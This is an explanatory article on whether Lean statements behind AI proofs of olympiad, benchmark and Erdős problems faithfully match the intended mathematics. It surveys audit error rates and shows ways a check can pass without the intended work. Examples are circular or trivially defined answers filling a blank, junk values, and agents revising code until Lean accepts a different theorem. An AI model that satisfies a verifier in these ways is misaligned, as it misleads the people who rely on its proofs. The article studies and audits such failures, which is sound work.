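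Even the informal statement of an olympiad problem can be uncertain. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of Lean statements of past problems, takes some of its English wording from several unofficial copies and notes that they often contradict each other. Myers also complained that many sources paraphrase the older problems.

### How to pose a question that has an answer

Four of the six problems in 2024 asked contestants to find something, such as all real numbers with a certain property. A Lean theorem has to state what the answer is. If a person writes the official answer into the statement, the prover only has to prove that it is correct. Lean users call this "easy mode". In "hard mode", the system also has to find the answer. Kevin Buzzard wrote in the thread that AlphaProof had used hard mode, and that otherwise he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

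Floris van Doorn, another participant, guessed what the company had given AlphaProof for Problem 1, and Wieser confirmed it. In essence it was this:

```
{α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _
```

The left side is the set of all α with the required property, and the underscore is a blank for the answer. A reader in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025) quotes the Nature paper's explanation of how the system filled the blank. Google DeepMind had a public model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generate hundreds of candidate answers using Python and some hand-written examples. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. According to Rute, it could disprove the bad ones quickly and concentrate on the rest. The correct answer was among the guesses for all four problems, including Problem 5, which AlphaProof couldn't prove.

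The blank creates another difficulty, because Lean has no definition of what counts as an answer. Wieser mentioned a safeguard, like the one in *Formal Conjectures*, that kept AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that would change the type of the equation. But this doesn't prevent circular answers. The left side of the equation could be copied into the blank, since it has the right type. The theorem would then be that a set equals itself, which has a one-word proof in Lean.

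The same thing can happen when the answer is a number. Problem 6 of 2025 concerns rectangular tiles on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares. The tiles may not overlap, and each row and each column must have exactly one uncovered square. The problem asks for the smallest possible number of tiles, which is 2112. Harmonic's version begins with this placeholder:

```
noncomputable def _ANSWER_ : ℕ := sorry
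```

The word `noncomputable` lets the definition describe a number without giving a way to calculate it. Someone could define the answer as "the smallest number of tiles that works". The proof would then only need to show that some arrangement works, for example by leaving the diagonal uncovered and covering each remaining square with its own tile. Lean would accept this as a proof of the completed statement, but any olympiad marker would reject it.

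So a person has to look at what went into the blank. This is easy when the answer is "the even integers" or 2112, but not for every research problem. In the 2024 thread, Bhavik Mehta cited Erdős Problem 581, in which the solver must "determine" a function. The solution recorded on Bloom's website gives good bounds on the function but doesn't describe it completely. Problem 29 requires an "explicit construction", a term that Mehta said is awkward to define precisely in Lean.

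A finished file also doesn't show who supplied the answer. The formal statement in the published proof of Problem 2 includes the answer, the single pair (1, 1), and would look the same if a person had put it there. Readers have to rely on the company's account that people formalized the problems and the system generated and formalized the answers.

### The gold-level provers of 2025

In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold level with solutions in ordinary language, which need no formal statement. Harmonic and ByteDance used Lean and followed much the same procedure as AlphaProof's makers, but they differed in how the answers got into the formal statements. All five non-geometry problems asked for an answer, as Myers (2025) pointed out in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, so this difference mattered more than in 2024.

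| | AlphaProof (2024) | Seed-Prover (2025) | Aristotle (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean statements | Translated by hand | Translated by human experts | Translated by hand |
| Source of the answers | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Seed1.6-Thinking | A language model with programming tools |
| How answers got into Lean | The system formalized its own candidates | The model proposed answers before the experts translated the problems | The prover received a statement containing the proposed answer |
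| Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2, outside Lean | Seed-Geometry, outside Lean | Harmonic's geometry solver, outside Lean |
| Judging | Gowers and Myers | The IMO certified the contest score | Harmonic announced the result and published its Lean files |
| Result | 4 problems, silver level | 4 problems by the deadline, 5 later | 5 problems, gold level |

ByteDance Seed (2025) reports a certified score of 30 points, a silver-medal performance, including two points for partial work on Problem 1. According to *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), ByteDance's system finished its proof of that problem, the fifth it solved, after the deadline.

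People examined Harmonic's announcement more closely in another chat thread, *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025). Myers asked whether the prover had worked in easy mode, since its input seemed to include the answers. Harmonic's chief executive replied that a separate system had proposed the answers, and that the prover was given only the final answer and none of the reasoning. Emily Riehl then asked whether that system had produced the complete Lean statements or only an answer for people to insert. According to the Harmonic Team's paper, people translated the problem statements but carried out no other formalization step. If a model found the answer, who typed it into Lean affects how much of the work the company can credit to its system, but doesn't change the theorem.

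Mehta noticed that the theorems in the published statement files didn't match those in the solution files, so anyone checking what Aristotle had proved needed to read the solution files. Harmonic's statement of Problem 4 also relied on a junk value. It picked a number's three largest proper divisors from a list, using an operation that returns a default value if the list is too short. The default should never matter if the Lean version includes the problem's condition that every number in the sequence has at least three proper divisors. Myers had used a different construction in his own version and said it had never occurred to him that anyone would put such an operation in a problem statement.

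Another weakness was that the proofs of Problems 3 and 4 used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a calculation by running compiled code. It adds an axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, to the three standard ones, and accepting such a proof means trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, checked the uses by hand and found them correct. Myers argued that a proof that needs such review has the status of an informal solution. He said the same of the geometry solutions, because they use a semi-formal language and depend on information read from diagrams.

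Myers also wanted all the companies to use the same Lean statements. Faithful translations of the same problem can differ in how hard they are to prove. Ralph Furman, for example, wondered whether a version of Problem 1 about natural numbers would be easier than one about lines in the plane. Myers had published *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, which proposed rules for translating IMO problems, and added his statements of the 2025 problems during the olympiad. Harmonic's chief executive said that no official Lean statements existed because there was no official AI competition. According to Myers, the IMO had been ready to provide them, but the companies had only wanted the problems in English.

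### What the olympiad results certify

Lean verified AlphaProof's proofs of three theorems in 2024 and Seed-Prover's and Aristotle's proofs of four theorems each in 2025, though some of Aristotle's proofs included the extra axiom. People judged that these theorems were the olympiad problems, first when writing the formal statements and then when reading them. Harmonic and Google DeepMind both had formalizers that could have produced the contest statements, but chose to have people write them.

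This arrangement is fairly safe for an olympiad. The problems are short and mostly need elementary concepts, and their authors and official solutions are available to settle doubts about their meaning. Myers's independent translation provides a further check for the three problems AlphaProof solved. The evidence for Aristotle's statements is a little weaker, since it comes from Harmonic's own translation and from volunteers who read the files after the announcement.

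## How often are formal statements unfaithful?

People wrote the contest statements for AlphaProof and its competitors, but people mistranslate mathematics too. Auditors of hand-written Lean collections have found problems in a sixth to more than half of the statements, depending on the collection and how strict the auditors were. Error rates for statements written by language models vary about as widely. The newest models appear to do much better on textbook material, though the evidence is still indirect.

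### Statements written by people

ProofNet is a set of 371 undergraduate textbook exercises, each with a Lean statement. People wrote the statements for the older Lean 3, and others ported them to Lean 4 with few changes. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the published Lean 4 entries, or 31.8%. *ReForm* (2025) presents a model that critiques and revises its own translations. The paper's expert annotators found errors in 38.5% of ProofNet's human-written statements and 16.4% of those in miniF2F, a collection of 488 problems from competitions and textbooks.

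A stricter review of miniF2F gave a much worse result. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the English and the Lean in more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. It classed 88 of the original Lean statements as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified, meaning that the formalizer had significantly altered the goal. A further 16 were impossible to prove.

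Specialists working slowly also make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 recent papers from the Annals, one of the top mathematics journals. They reviewed every statement by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found formalization mistakes in 11 of the 50 (22%). For another seven, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one paper bounds a positive quantity by an expression containing log ℓ but doesn't exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails.

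The 22% error rate remained after human review, even though the team had mostly picked the theorems that were easiest to state. They fixed the mistakes before releasing the collection and know of none since. By October 2, 2026, AI provers had proved 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are not false, but some could still be weaker than the original theorems.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) used automated checks to search for errors in about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical certificate that something was wrong. In one combinatorics problem, the hypotheses required that no number smaller than *N* be a period of a certain sequence. But the definition counted 0 as a period of every sequence, so the theorem was vacuous. The totals are not error rates, as the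 paper warns, because many of the 13 versions are copies or subsets of each other, and many warnings concern a subtraction or division that might be harmless in context.

### Errors that help a prover and errors that don't

Volunteers wrote the early statements in *Formal Conjectures* by hand, while most recent submissions involve AI tools. The audit that found 14 of 100 statements unfaithful drew on corrections already made in the repository and on further checks by people and language models. *Formal Conjectures* calls the result a lower bound. The 100 statements were 50 solved research problems, 34 small tests of definitions and 16 textbook or supporting results. The rate for open conjectures could well be higher, because mistakes in them are harder to catch.

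The errors distort a prover's score by much less than 14 points. The four unprovable statements limit every system's score to 96, and the three weakened ones could add at most three undeserved points. The best system in the paper, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean, proved 68 statements, at least 65 of which were not weakened.

The seven statements that had only shifted in meaning are harmless in a benchmark, which just needs problems that are hard enough. But they can mislead someone who wants to know whether a particular theorem is true, because a proof of a different statement may not establish the intended one. For that reader, as many as ten of the 14 errors could lead to a checked proof that doesn't support the claim.

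In miniF2F, far more errors made a problem too easy than made it unprovable. Ospanov and colleagues ran five provers on the original and the corrected statements. Of the 81 oversimplified problems, the strongest prover, Goedel-V2, solved 73 before correction and 55 after. The weakest, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, solved 47 before and 17 after. Correcting the 16 unprovable statements allowed Goedel-V2 to solve nine of them.

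### Statements written by models

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful measurement of how faithful model-written statements are. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis, using search tools and feedback from Lean, and 198 of the translations (87.2%) compiled. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded each one for faithfulness. Only 131 (57.7% of the 227) got at least 9 out of 10 from both.

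A human expert examined 70 of the accepted translations and judged 67 faithful. Three reviewers working blind examined all 67 rejected translations and, by majority vote, found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. These figures imply that about 60 of the 198 translations that compiled, or 30%, were unfaithful.

One of the errors came from a junk value. The textbook says that a nonempty set of real *n* × *n* matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the hypotheses of the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity.

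With feedback from Lean, the agent produced many more faithful statements, but also many more unfaithful ones that compiled. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 got 54 statements to compile, and the judges accepted 45. With Lean's error messages, it got 203 to compile, and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps repairing its code until Lean accepts it can end up stating a different theorem.

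Harmonic's Aristotle did better on a random sample of 60 of the same statements. Fifty-three of its translations compiled, and the three reviewers found six of those (11%) unfaithful.

### From 97% to 36%

A system that starts from a problem in English has to formalize it correctly and then prove it. On miniF2F, the reported accuracies were 97% for formalizing and 69% for proving. If the two kinds of failure were independent, a combined system would solve about 67% of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues connected published formalizers to published provers, compared each theorem proved with the original problem, and found a best accuracy of about 36%.

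In their detailed results, a better combination, Goedel-V2 with the formalizer Kimina, reached 49.2% on the test half of miniF2F. Lean had accepted its proofs for 77.5% of the problems, so more than a third of the accepted proofs were of oversimplified versions.

Part of the drop came from how earlier researchers had measured formalizing. The 97% came from a language model that judged the output of a translator called Herald. Lean experts who checked Herald's output accepted about 66%. The comparison is a little unfair to Herald, which had 128 attempts at each problem, because the experts looked only at the first attempt that compiled. With a single attempt per problem, the automatic judge was stricter than the experts, accepting 58.6% of Kimina's translations of the test problems while the experts accepted 88.1%.

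The rest of the drop came largely from miniF2F itself, whose Lean statements were often easier than the real problems. Provers had been tested on these statements and did worse on faithful translations. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected both the English and the Lean, the score for Kimina combined with Goedel-V2 rose from 49.2% to 69.7%. The same combination scored 61.5% on a harder version that restores the original competition wording and often requires the system to find the answer.

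### Whole textbooks and research papers

In 2026, AI agents began to formalize entire books, where a mistake in one definition can affect every theorem that uses it. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the Lean statements from three such projects with their English counterparts. The model was supposed to accept a Lean statement if it was equivalent to the English or stronger. It rejected 18% of 1,438 statements from RepoProver's formalization of a book on algebraic combinatorics, and 25% of 1,864 statements produced by another system, M2F. It rejected 42% of 95 statements from OpenMath, the team's own formalization of a book on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject on which Mathlib has very little. OpenMath's code contains no `sorry` and no extra axioms, so the usual checks would have found nothing wrong.

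Some of OpenMath's theorems had extra hypotheses, and some of its definitions covered only part of what the book defines. One theorem in the book covers *n* × *n* matrices for every *n*, but the Lean version is seven separate theorems, for *n* = 1 to 7.

Two of the researchers rechecked 20 of the OpenMath verdicts. They agreed with all ten acceptances but only eight of the ten rejections, which suggests that the true rate is closer to a third than to 42%. The figure for M2F is weaker evidence about faithfulness because, for all but 30 of its statements, the judge compared the Lean code with a comment that M2F had generated rather than with the book. *M2F* (2026) reports a human audit against the source text, in which none of the textbook theorems used to test its prover needed changes. The two audits used different English texts, and possibly different statements, so they don't directly contradict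 each other.

There is less evidence on AI translations of research papers. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author checked seven machine-written statements from research articles and found four faithful. Of the other three, one covered only one direction of an equivalence, and another had a `sorry` in its central definition. Seven statements are too few to estimate a rate from.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

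| Written by | Statements | Judged by | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | ProofNet, Lean 4 versions | Poiroux and colleagues | 31.8% |
| People | ProofNet | Annotators for *ReForm* | 38.5% |
| People | miniF2F | Annotators for *ReForm* | 16.4% |
| People | 50 *Annals* theorems, after human review | Language models, checked by Browning and colleagues | 22% |
| People and models | 100 from *Formal Conjectures*, none open | People and language models | At least 14% |
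| GPT-5.2 agent | 198 compiling textbook statements | Language models and reviewers for Zhang and colleagues | About 30% |
| Aristotle | 53 compiling textbook statements | Three reviewers for Zhang and colleagues | 11% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 from one textbook | Language model for Meek and colleagues | 18% |
| OpenMath | 95 from one textbook | Language model for Meek and colleagues | 42% |

An average of the last column would mean very little, partly because the material differs in difficulty. When the same automatic judge graded all three sets, the smaller ReForm model correctly translated 87.7% of miniF2F's test problems, but only 65.6% of ProofNet's and 57.3% of a set of Putnam problems.

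Translations are also more often unfaithful when the source text contains mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the system tended to correct it, whereas a faithful translation would have kept it.

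Judges often disagree, even when they are experts looking at the same code. The three reviewers of the statement about matrices gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Feng and colleagues describe a ProofNet exercise about a vector space, which the Lean version restricts to complex scalars. ProofNet's makers accepted this version, but later annotators rejected it because the textbook says elsewhere, though not in the exercise, that its scalars can be real or complex.

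Researchers also define "faithful" differently. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list another ProofNet exercise as defective because the Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The exercise is to prove that some subspace meets the kernel of a linear map only in 0 and has the same image as the whole space. Any complement of the kernel has both properties, and every subspace has a complement by the axiom of choice, so the condition is unnecessary and the Lean statement is a true generalization. It would count as faithful under the rule that Meek and colleagues used, but not under a rule that requires it to mean the same as the original exercise.

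Feng and colleagues' own benchmark has 296 unfaithful items out of 460, but this doesn't estimate how often formalizers fail, because the benchmark was assembled to test judges. Counts of corrections are also unreliable as error rates. Browning and colleagues count 511 corrected misformalizations among 3,604 statements in the *Formal Conjectures* repository, which would give a rate of 14%, while the project's own paper counts 291 among 7,559, or 4%.

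### Do stronger models make fewer errors?

Models have improved quickly on ProofNet. In the 2023 paper that introduced the benchmark, human checkers accepted at most 16.1% of translations. GPT-4o reached 45.1% when Poiroux and colleagues let it make 50 attempts per exercise, and the smaller ReForm model reached 69.4% in 2025. These figures count code that doesn't compile as a failure, so part of the gain comes from models writing more Lean that compiles.

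Zhang and colleagues also had two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, translate their 227 textbook statements, with one attempt each and no tools. About 95% of the translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations for 83.3% of the statements, compared with 20.7% for its own translations under the same conditions.

Most of the remaining rejections seem to be the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed them and found a real translation error in only 1 of GPT-6 Astra's 25 rejected statements and 3 of Opus 5.5's 29. This pattern is expected if the translators improve and the judge doesn't. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful statements and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a translator's statements are unfaithful, the judge rejects 34% of all its statements, and about four in five rejections are correct. If only 1%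 are unfaithful, the translator's reported failure rate is still about 11%, but only one rejection in twelve is correct.

The real error rates of the two newer models are unknown. The errors found amount to 0.5% and 1.4% of their compiling translations, but these are lower bounds because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Opus 5.5 also reviewed its own work, and in a test against human verdicts, the review procedure missed about one error in six. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. Short textbook statements are an easier test than a whole book in a field that Mathlib barely covers. The agents that wrote OpenMath ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so OpenMath's error rate may not apply to newer models.

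## What did AI provers prove when they solved Erdős problems?

In November 2025, AI provers began to settle open problems from Bloom's catalogue with proofs in Lean. After Lean accepted a proof, people still had to work out whether the theorem was the one Erdős had asked about. Erdős died in 1996, so he could not clarify what he meant. In several cases, the question had two or three versions, and the theorem was one of them.

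### Problem 124: the easier version

Problem 124 concerns a few different whole numbers *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of a given number used at most once. For example, 30 = 3³ + 3¹. Harmonic's Aristotle proved in Lean that the answer is yes.

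A short argument is enough. The powers of 3, 4 and 7, in order, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Each is at most 1 more than the sum of all the earlier ones. So if the earlier powers can make every number from 0 to their sum, the next power extends that range without leaving a gap. The condition on the fractions guarantees the same bound on each power for any choice of bases. If *P* is the next power, the earlier powers of each base *d* add up to at least (*P* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so by the condition the total over all the bases is at least *P* − 1.

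The news reached the Lean community's chat on November 30, in a thread called *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Buzzard wanted someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy", and said there seemed to be an issue with Google DeepMind's formal version. That version had an extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't need it.

Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem that Erdős posed in two fairly obscure 1997 collections. But a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li contains a harder version, and as far as Bloom could tell, the AI's proof had no bearing on it. In the harder version, the bases have no common factor, and the sum may use only powers with exponents above a chosen value. The argument for the easier version fails there at the first step, because it needs 1 as one of the powers.

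Bloom thought the solved version was about as hard as a competition problem, and he wouldn't have been surprised if it had appeared in a competition. The problem had been open for nearly 30 years, but he doubted that anyone had seriously tried it, and he hadn't tried it himself before adding it to his website. He speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind and miswrote it in 1997. As weak evidence against this, he noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, so its authors may have overlooked it.

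### Problem 728: a question that needed repair

Problem 728 is about factorials, such as 4! = 1 · 2 · 3 · 4. If *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, how large can the gap *a* + *b* − *n* be? For *a* = 5, *b* = 3 and *n* = 6, the gap is 2, and 5! · 3! = 720 divides 6! · 2! = 1440.

Without further conditions, the question is trivial. If *b* = *n*, both products equal *a*! *n*!, so the first divides the second, and the gap is *a*, which can be any number.

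*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how people revised the question after AI had proved one version of it. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof from Aristotle, based on an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem's wording on Bloom's website was vague at the time, and the proof settled one reading of it. People on the site's forum agreed that this was only a partial result and identified the version they thought Erdős had intended. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and on January 6 Aristotle produced a Lean proof of it.

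The theorem starts with any constants 0 < *C*₁ < *C*₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2. It establishes that infinitely many triples (*a*, *b*, *n*) satisfy all of the following:

- *a* and *b* both lie between ε*n* and (1 − ε)*n*;
- *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!;
- *a* + *b* − *n* lies between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n*.

The first condition excludes the trivial case *b* = *n*. The logarithm comes from an older result of Erdős, who showed that if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! without the extra factorial, the gap is at most a constant times log *n*. The new theorem is that the extra factorial allows gaps as large as any chosen multiple of log *n*.

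People settled on the intended question after seeing a proof, but they don't seem to have chosen it to suit the AI, since that proof didn't cover it and the AI systems had to do more work. The theorem's answer to "how large" can also be improved. Terence Tao noticed that the same argument works for gaps up to exp(*c*√(log *n*)) for some small constant *c*, which eventually exceeds every multiple of log *n*.

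Sothanaphan describes this as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI working autonomously. A search of the literature found no earlier solution. Forum participants asked Carl Pomerance, who had published on closely related questions in 2015. He replied that his method should give a similar result, and he soon wrote up a proof.

### AlphaProof Nexus: nine statements out of 353

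In the thread on Problem 124, Myers had suggested running an AI on everything in the Formal Conjectures collection and reporting all the successes, failures and faulty statements. Google DeepMind did much of this for the Erdős problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AlphaProof Nexus. In its most elaborate form, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise partial Lean proofs, and AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. The system can edit only marked parts of the file, so it can't change the theorem to suit its proof.

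The team ran it on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems in the collection as of early February 2026. It resolved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement was faithful to the original conjecture.

The nine statements come from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a later benchmark of open problems, counts four of the seven (26, 125, 152 and 846) as unambiguously resolved. The table shows the status as of mid-2026.

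| Statement | What the system proved | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 12(i) and 12(ii) | A fairly dense set can avoid having any element that divides the sum of two larger ones | Whether the reciprocals of such a set can add up to infinity |
| 26, a variant | Some sets have too few multiples, however one shifts the set | – |
| 125 | A certain set of sums has lower density zero | Whether its upper density is also zero |
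| 138, a variant | The differences between successive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit | The main question, about how fast the numbers themselves grow |
| 152 | If all pairwise sums from a large set are different, many of these sums have no neighbour among the others | – |
| 741(i) | A set whose sums have positive upper density splits into two parts with the same property | The same question for lower density |
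| 741(ii) | The sums from some set cover every number, but however one splits the set, the sums from one part leave arbitrarily long gaps | – |
| 846 | A set of points in the plane can pass a test on its finite subsets without being a finite union of sets with no three points on a line | – |

Part (i) of Problem 12 asks for a set with at least a constant times √*N* elements up to *N*, and part (ii) concerns sets with nearly *N* elements. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that the answer to (ii) implies the answer to (i), but they list both results because the system found the proofs separately. Both questions date from 1970, and after the team shared its proofs, someone noticed that a small change to the construction in the 1970 paper would have answered them.

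The paper's written theorem for part (ii) is stronger than what its written proof shows, because the quantifiers are in the wrong order. The theorem states that a single set has, for every ε > 0, at least *N*^(1−ε) elements up to every large *N*. But the proof fixes the exponent first and then builds a set for it, and that set is too sparse for much smaller values of ε. The original question allows a different set for each ε, so the proof still answers it.

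The variant solved for Problem 138 contributes little to the main question. The van der Waerden number *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* such that every two-colouring of the numbers from 1 to *N* contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. The main question is whether the *k*th root of *W*(*k*) tends to infinity. The system proved that *W*(*k* + 1) is at least *W*(*k*) + *k*, which settles a variant that Erdős also posed.

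The proof is short. Colour the numbers up to *W*(*k*) − 1 so that no *k* evenly spaced ones match, then add *k* more numbers one at a time. Colour each new number red unless this would complete *k* + 1 evenly spaced red numbers, in which case colour it blue. This could fail only at a number *x* where blue would also complete *k* + 1 evenly spaced numbers. Let *r* and *s* be the spacings of the red and blue progressions that end just before *x*. Both spacings are less than *k*, so *x* − *rs* belongs to both progressions and would have to be red and blue at once. But adding up the increases gives growth of only about *k*²/2, whose *k*th root tends to 1, so the main question remained open.

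For Problem 26, the system proved more than Erdős had asked. Erdős considered sets of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity. He asked whether one can always add some *k* to every element so that almost every whole number is a multiple of an element of the shifted set. Ruzsa had already found a simple counterexample. Tenenbaum had proposed a weaker claim that might still have been true, and the system refuted it with a set for which, whatever *k* is added, fewer than three quarters of whole numbers are multiples of an element of the shifted set. Tsoukalas and colleagues leave out the condition on the reciprocals when they summarize the original question in a sentence, though their theorem includes it. Without that condition, the set {1} is a counterexample, because at most half of all whole numbers are multiples of the element in any of its shifts.

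### Three meanings of "density"

Erdős often asked whether a set has "positive density". The natural density of a set is the limit of the proportion of numbers up to *N* that belong to it, but this limit may not exist. For instance, the proportion of numbers with an odd number of digits swings forever between about 1/11 and 10/11, so the set of these numbers has lower density 1/11, upper density 10/11, and no natural density.

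For Problem 125, let *A* be the numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1, and let *B* be the same for base 4. Does the set of sums *A* + *B* have positive density? The system first found a proof with "density" read as natural density. The team then took this to be the wrong reading and changed the statement to lower density, which the system also resolved. In condensed form, the final theorem is:

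```
A := {x : ℕ | (digits 3 x).toFinset ⊆ {0, 1}}
B := {x : ℕ | (digits 4 x).toFinset ⊆ {0, 1}}
answer(False) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity
```

The system filled in `False`, so the theorem states that the lower density is not positive. The proof uses places where a power of 3 is very close to a power of 4. It shows that from any starting point there is a much larger *N* at which the proportion has dropped by at least 1%, and repeating this step pushes the proportion towards zero. The proof bounds the proportion only at these values of *N*, so the upper density could still be positive.

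The answer to Problem 741(i) depends on which kind of density is meant. The problem is whether a set *A* whose sums of pairs have positive density can always be split into two parts so that the sums of pairs from each part also have positive density. The system proved that the answer is no for natural density. Bloom then suggested that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the system proved that the answer is yes for that version. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the version with lower density is still open.

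| Reading of "density" | 125: is it positive? | 741(i): can one always split the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | No | No |
| Lower | No | Open |
| Upper | Open | Yes |

Bloom's website now marks Problem 741 as solved, which is reasonable if he is right about what Erdős meant. But if nobody had questioned the first result, the website could have recorded the opposite answer to part (i), supported by a Lean proof.

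### The missing count

Myers had also wanted a report of the faulty statements an AI exposed. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that the system identified "several misformalizations" but don't give a number. The nine results are those left after experts read the statements.

The accepted results still give a rough lower limit on the share that were for faulty statements. Lean accepted the nine final proofs and at least two others, the natural-density results for 125 and 741(i), which the paper gives as examples of misformalization. So at least 2 of 11 accepted results, or 18%, were for statements that the team later changed. The share would be higher if the system proved or disproved other faulty statements. It covers only statements that the system resolved, and faulty ones may be easier to resolve than faithful ones.

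### The integer sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried the system on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, for which a Gemini-based agent wrote the Lean statements. Gemini chose 500 conjectures from 2,649, and the team dropped eight for technical reasons. The system proved 44 of the remaining 492.

Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the Lean definition of the sequence gave the right first few terms. One of the sequences counts the nonempty subsets of {1, …, *n*} whose average is a whole number, and it begins 1, 2, 5, 8. If a formalizer left out "nonempty" and required only that a subset's size divide its sum, the empty set would count too, because 0 divides 0. The sequence would then begin 2, 3, 6, 9 and fail the test at the first term.

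The test can't catch a mistake in the conjecture itself. Many of these conjectures have the form "*a*(*npᵏ*) and *a*(*npᵏ*⁻¹) differ by a multiple of *p*³ᵏ" for every prime *p* ≥ 5. If the formalizer wrote *p*²ᵏ instead, the conjecture would be weaker, but the first few terms would still be right. The safeguard against such errors was a person reading the statement.

According to *OEIS Open*, a person reviewed all 44 resolved conjectures and found no misformalizations. But the original paper reports proofs of 44 conjectures "that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and previously unproven", which could also mean that the team discarded others. If the 44 were all that the system proved, the review is good evidence that errors are rare in this kind of statement, but if they were what remained after the review, we can't infer from them how often the formalizer made mistakes.

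Nobody has reported a similar review of the other 448 statements. *OEIS Open* tested newer models on the whole set and says that some of the statements are probably misformalized. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492, so most of its results concern unreviewed statements. The lack of review matters little for comparing models, but anyone who wants to cite one of those results as a theorem should read the formal statement first.

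### "A version" and "the version"

The extra hypothesis in Problem 124 was a translation error, which a reader can find by comparing the Lean code with the English. In Problem 728, the English itself is missing a condition, and in 918 it likely contains a typo. A faithful translation of such a text states the wrong problem, and comparing the Lean with the English can't reveal that.

If a problem's author is still available, they can clarify what they meant. Problem 57 on Green's list is whether two collections of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for functions with real values. Green then explained in a personal communication that he had meant complex values. The system couldn't immediately solve that version, but a numerical search found a possible counterexample. The team formalized the claim that this example disproves the intended conjecture, and the system proved that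 claim.

To work out what Erdős meant by a problem, people have to rely on old papers and on their sense of what would have interested him. Even then, it can be too strong to say that a prover answered the wrong question. Erdős published the easier version of 124 twice, so Aristotle did solve one of his problems. Whether it solved Problem 124 depends on what Bloom's catalogue includes under that number. Myers made a similar point in the thread, saying that there is no clear line between solved and unsolved problems, partly because a literal statement can be much easier than the intended one.

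When Bloom selected problems for *FrontierMath Erdős*, he decided in advance which question a proof had to answer. If an entry contained several possible questions, he chose the one that seemed to capture its spirit, which was usually the hardest. For Problem 138 he chose the question about the *k*th root, so a proof about the differences would no longer count.

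## What do the Lean files behind the major results of 2026 state?

For some of the major results of 2026, as in Bloom's benchmark, people wrote the formal statement before anyone had a proof. For others, the company that announced the result also supplied the formal statement, which sometimes covers much less than the accompanying paper. Checking a statement can mean reading one line about whole numbers or thousands of lines of definitions.

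| Result | What the Lean theorem covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | The whole theorem | – |
| Riemann hypothesis | The hypothesis and its analogue for Dirichlet L-functions | Other L-functions |
| Jacobian conjecture | A counterexample | The case of two variables |
| Hopf problem | The six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | – |
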